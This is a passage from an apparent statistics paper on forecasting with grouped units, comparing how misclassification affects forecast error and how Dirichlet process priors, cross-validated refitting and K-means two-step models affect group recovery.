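| Distance between the intercepts | Units in the wrong group | Increase in MSFE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 5.9% |
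| 1 | 4% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.02% | 0.1% |

The forecaster makes many mistakes when the groups are almost identical, but these barely reduce accuracy, and mistakes are very rare when the groups are far apart. The loss of accuracy is greatest when the groups are about 2.4 standard errors apart, a distance of 0.67 in this example. Averaging over possible groupings would reduce these losses, but a prior can still help or hurt most when the groups partly overlap. This agrees with Zhang's finding that beliefs about which units belong together help most when the groups are not well separated. A simulation with very distinct groups is therefore a weak test of sensitivity to the prior.

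Refitting a model in a second stage can reduce the influence of α, but it can also introduce other errors. Rafe and Das used the Dirichlet process only to explore how many groups were plausible. They then chose a number from two to six by cross-validation, so α did not directly determine the number of groups, and re-estimated everything, including group membership. Cross-validation picked five groups, the same number as the first stage, and the refitted model had a lower error.

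Zhang's two-step model also has a second stage, but it keeps the first-stage groups fixed. The first stage uses K-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each unit to the nearest group centre and recalculates the centres. K-means severely underestimated the number of groups in all the simulations, and the second stage could not separate units that K-means had wrongly put together. The two-step model forecast less accurately than the one that estimated groups and coefficients together.
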